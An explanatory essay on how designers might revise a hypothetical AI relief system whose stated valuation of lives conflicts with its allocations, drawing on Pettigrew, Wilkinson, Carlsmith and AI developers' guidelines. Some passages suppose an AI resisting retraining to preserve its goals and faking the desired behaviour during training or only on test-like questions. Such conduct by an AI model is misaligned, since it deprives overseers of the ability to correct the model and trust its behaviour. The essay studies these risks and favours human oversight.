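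Watson once held that valuing something is judging it good. If that is right, and the system's statement is a real judgement, the system already values lives linearly. Its allocations are then mistakes by its own standard, and retraining the system to change them corrects an error.

On the surface account, the system's values are mostly the pattern in what it does, so the same retraining gives it a new goal. The designers cannot claim to be helping the system pursue a goal it already had, so they need an independent reason to think the new one is better, such as the argument that each death is equally bad for the person who dies.

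"Twice as bad" may also be just a phrase the system picked up from its training text, with no influence on anything else it does. The designers could make its words match its allocations by training it to say "23% worse". This would give users a more accurate description of the system, but the system would still allocate money as before.

The designers could test whether the judgement has any influence by showing the system several of its own allocations side by side, with the expected deaths for each, and asking whether it would change any. If it revises them and then allocates differently in new cases with different wording, it is using the judgement as a standard. If it apologises but repeats the pattern, it probably isn't. A single apology is weak evidence because training rewards agreeable answers.

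The distress ratings are the weakest candidate for the system's values, since the system may not feel any distress. If its allocations do not depend on the ratings, the designers can leave the ratings unrevised.

### Retraining, calculating or asking people

The designers could train the system's choices to fit its stated judgement by giving it thousands of practice decisions and rewarding it for choosing the option with the fewest expected deaths. But the system might learn to do this only when a question looks like a test, and still choose as before when the death tolls are scattered through a long report.

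The agent might also learn more than intended. According to *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the values and behaviour it wants its Claude models to have, training a model on even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its understanding of who it is. For example, a model that learns to always recommend professional help, even when this is not in the person's interest, might come to see itself as something that cares more about protecting itself than about the person. A system rewarded only for reducing totals might similarly learn that individuals do not matter much.

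The designers could also give the system an explicit value function. The system would estimate the probabilities and numbers of deaths, and a short program would calculate which option is best. The designers would have to define "twice as bad" carefully. Pettigrew (2017) compares utility with temperature in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. It makes no sense to say that one city is four times as hot as another, because the ratio depends on whether we use Celsius or Fahrenheit, but ratios between *differences* in temperature are the same on both scales. The function should therefore make the difference in value between no deaths and 2,000 deaths twice the difference between no deaths and 1,000.

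An explicit function is easy to inspect, and it gives the same answer regardless of how a question is worded if the estimates stay the same. But it contains only what the designers remembered to include. If it counts deaths but not injuries or consent, the system will accept any number of injuries to reduce expected deaths by a tiny amount.

The designers could instead leave the conflict unresolved and have the system refer hard cases to people. This makes sense if they do not know whether the judgement or the choices are right. But the system has to recognise the hard cases, and this mismatch appears only when it compares disasters, so a system that assessed one disaster at a time might never refer anything. The people who receive the cases may be scope insensitive too, so the system should show them the options side by side.

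The system also needs a rule for what to do while it waits. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) told models to default to inaction when two of its highest-level principles conflicted. Most of those principles were prohibitions, which a model can usually obey by doing nothing. That would be a poor rule for the relief system, because people will die while it does nothing.

### A one-in-a-trillion chance

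A more serious problem is that a strictly linear value function can favour a tiny chance of a huge benefit over a certain smaller one. Suppose the system can save five people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10 trillion. The gamble saves 10 people on average, because $10^{-12}\times10^{13}=10$, so the system takes it and lets the five die, even though it will almost certainly save nobody.

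The decision also depends on a probability that nobody could estimate. If the real chance is one in three trillion, the gamble saves only 3.3 people on average, and the system should save the five. Someone could also exploit the system by promising to save an enormous number of people in return for the relief budget, a problem that Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging. If the system is not convinced, they can promise to save more people. The system is safe only if the probability it gives to such a promise falls at least as fast as the promised number rises.

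The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) against simply rejecting such gambles. He uses "fanaticism" to mean always preferring some tiny chance of a vast enough benefit to a modest benefit that is certain. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas explain the difficulty with rejecting them, using the example of a dying person who holds a ticket for extra years of life and repeatedly swaps it for one that offers far more years but is slightly less likely to work.

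The same argument applies to rescues. At first, the system can save five people for certain. It can trade this for a 99% chance of saving 50, then that for a 98% chance of saving 500, and so on. Each trade multiplies the number of people by 10 and reduces the chance of success by 1% of its current value. Every trade looks good, but after 2,750 of them the chance of saving anyone is less than one in a trillion.

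Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory has one of three unattractive implications. On a *reckless* theory, the final gamble is worth taking. On a *timid* theory, one of the trades is not worth making, even though the possible gain is enormous and the extra risk is small. On the remaining theories, "better than" is not transitive.

A bounded valuation is timid. For example, the system could value saving N people at

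$$v(N)=\frac{N}{1+N/K},$$

where K is a ceiling of 10 billion. Saving five people is worth almost exactly 5, while the one-in-a-trillion gamble is worth about 0.01, so the system saves the five. At ordinary scales the curve is almost straight, and saving 2,000 people is worth 1.9999998 times as much as saving 1,000. The system can therefore follow its linear judgement in any real disaster and still refuse the gamble.

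Another possibility is to keep the valuation linear but ignore any chance below, say, one in a billion. The table compares the three approaches.

| Choice | Linear | Bounded at 10 billion | Linear, ignoring chances below one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 for certain, or a 60% chance of 2,000 | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |
| 5 for certain, or a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10 trillion | Gamble | Save the 5 | Save the 5 |
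| 10 trillion for certain, or a 99% chance of 10,000 trillion | Gamble | Save the 10 trillion | Gamble |

The last row shows the drawback of the bounded valuation. When the numbers of people are far above the ceiling, the system will not accept even a 1% risk to save a thousand times as many.

Wilkinson objects that ignoring small chances makes decisions depend absurdly on tiny differences in probability. If the threshold is one in a billion, the system might ignore a chance just below it but give up almost anything for a chance just above it. This policy is also dangerous for a system that makes a huge number of decisions. If a billion decisions each carry an independent one-in-two-billion risk of killing someone, the system will ignore all of these risks, although there is a 39% chance of at least one death.

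Wilkinson also argues that avoiding fanaticism can make decisions depend on distant people whom they do not affect. The bounded curve has this problem if the system applies it to everyone who ever lives. If there are B people it cannot affect, saving another g people adds

$$v(B+g)-v(B)=\frac{K^2g}{(B+K)(B+K+g)}.$$

With this formula, the one-in-a-trillion gamble is better than saving the five once $B+K$ exceeds about 10 trillion. The system's decision about five people nearby would then depend on how many people live in other galaxies. Wilkinson adds that such an agent may rank one option above another even though it knows it would reverse the ranking whatever it learned about those distant people. The system could avoid this by counting only the people it saves itself, but it would then be valuing its own record of saving people.

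The linear function is still not safe, because anyone could enter a very large number, even though a relief system will rarely, if ever, have to choose between trillions of lives. The designers could use the function only for numbers and probabilities that ordinary evidence can support, and have people review any claim outside that range. This would prevent an unsupported estimate from determining where the money goes, but it would not answer Wilkinson's objections, since the boundary would be somewhat arbitrary.

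### Whether the system would accept the change

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an advanced AI system would usually try to preserve its goals, a tendency Nick Bostrom later called "goal-content integrity". In the expected utility theory that Pettigrew sets out, an agent evaluates an action by how much it currently values each possible result, weighted by that result's probability. Accepting a new goal is also an action. The agent would then pursue the new goal, which usually leads to worse results by the standard of its present one, so it has a reason to refuse.

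Suppose the relief system expects to choose between saving 1,000 people for certain and a 60% chance of saving 2,000. On the 0.3 curve, the certain rescue is worth 7.94 units and the gamble 5.87, so retraining the system to gamble would lose about 2 units per decision. On its linear judgement, the retraining would be an improvement because each decision would save 200 more people on average. Whether the system resisted or welcomed the retraining would therefore depend on whether its valuation or its judgement controlled that response.

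This argument gives a system a reason to keep its goals, but other considerations can outweigh that reason. For example, the system may care about having the right goals or about letting people correct it. But a system that did want to keep its curved valuation would have a reason to act during training as if its valuation were linear, then go back to its old choices afterwards. This is another reason to test a retrained system on real tasks.

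Pettigrew asks which values a person should use to make decisions when they expect their values to change: their present ones, their future ones, those they will hold for longest, or some mixture. In one example, Deborah can conceive a child now, while she has a virus that would give the child a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around 40, or wait two weeks and avoid the risk. If she conceives now, she will probably come to love that child so much that she would not prefer to have had a healthier child instead. But her later approval is a poor reason to conceive now. Similarly, a retrained system will probably approve of its new values, whatever they are, so its approval does not show that the retraining was right.

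Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of a person's values at different times. For the relief system, the result depends on how the designers match the scales of its present curve and the linear valuation. With equal weights, if they count one life as one unit on both scales, the certain rescue scores 504 and the gamble 603. If they count saving all 2,000 people as one unit on both, the certain rescue scores 0.66 and the gamble 0.60. The designers therefore need a reason to prefer one of the scales before they can use the average to choose between the options.

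People sometimes try to bind their future selves. Pettigrew's Fernando, for example, can irrevocably commit part of his pension to charity, although he expects that by the time he retires he will prefer to give it to his children. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi discusses a smaller case, in which someone tells an AI model not to let them order sweets on impulse. Under OpenAI's rules, the person can later explicitly cancel this instruction, but thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly. Binding the relief system would be riskier, because any mistake its designers made in its value function would be harder to correct.

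### Feelings about feelings and idealised values

A system that could change itself might report wishing it cared more about large disasters. Wei Dai warns that our bad feelings about our own feelings did not develop as instructions for rewiring our brains. One participant in the same discussion suggested that they mostly help us fit in, because we feel bad about a feeling when it breaks our group's norms. A language model's regret deserves even more caution, because it may only repeat what people have written about caring too little.

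In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious guide called *coherent extrapolated volition*. An AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed. The designers would not have to decide how much one life should count against a holiday, because the system would take the answer from those wishes.

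Carlsmith doubts that there is a single correct way to improve someone. More information corrects factual mistakes, but it does not settle conflicts between basic values. A person could know every fact about a famine and still not know whether to multiply their concern for one victim by the number of victims or divide their concern for the whole group by that number. The order in which people learn things may matter too. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an altruist discovers that reading a novel, which contains no false statements, would turn them into an egoist. It is unclear whether their improved self should have read it. Someone who studied death tolls before reading survivors' memoirs might also end up with different values from someone who did the reverse.

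We could let people choose how to improve themselves, but their present preferences about this may conflict or be mistaken. We could instead ask what their improved selves would choose, but that assumes we already know how to improve them. Requiring the improved self to approve of the process is not enough, because brainwashing could also produce approval. An extremely well-informed self might also be so alien that we couldn't tell whether it had discovered something valuable or made a mistake. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain recommending that the world be filled with intricate patterns of light, for reasons he cannot understand.

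Carlsmith treats idealised selves as advisors whom we can follow or ignore. They can still be useful if they disagree with one another, since an option that almost all of them reject is probably a mistake. Most of the plausible advisors would tell the relief system to save 2,000 strangers before 1,000 others, but they might disagree about whether it should give up five certain rescues for a tiny chance of rescuing trillions. The designers would therefore have more reason to revise the system's values in the first case than in the second.

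One reader suggested improving people in small steps, with each version approving the next. Designers could retrain a system in the same way, checking its choices after each change. The reader admitted that the stepwise approach works best for obvious problems and becomes less useful once only hard questions remain.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules and decision procedures. It wants Claude to weigh the considerations in each case, which is closer to treating the number of victims as one important consideration than to applying a formula. But it thinks firm rules make sense when mistakes would be very costly, when a model's judgement may not be robust enough, or when people could otherwise profit by manipulating the model. The last condition seems to cover promises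 to save trillions of people in return for money, so a rule against acting on them could fit this approach.

Anthropic is more specific about who may correct a model's values. It asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, including people's ability to correct its dispositions, even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning. Anthropic's explanation is that training is imperfect, so a model could have harmful values or mistaken views that people need to find and correct. It says that this does not require blind obedience. (Carlsmith wrote significant parts of the document.)

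OpenAI gives its models a different role. In an account of its approach published before the latest Model Spec, OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. The models should follow the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI did not want to train them to decide which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society. Under this approach, a relief system could calculate how many lives each budget would save, but it should not move money on its own authority just because a different allocation would save more.

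The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgement when their instructions do not cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. But a passage that thezvi quotes from the new version warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants or what future society should choose. A model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat that prediction as the user's decision. This counts against a model working out humanity's idealised wishes and acting on them by itself.

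Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the update also added explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. According to thezvi, models should support attempts to correct them or shut them down, and report signs of misalignment and any disagreement with people's decisions. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes. A relief system that followed this guidance would tell its designers that its allocations did not match its stated judgement, and let them decide whether to retrain it.
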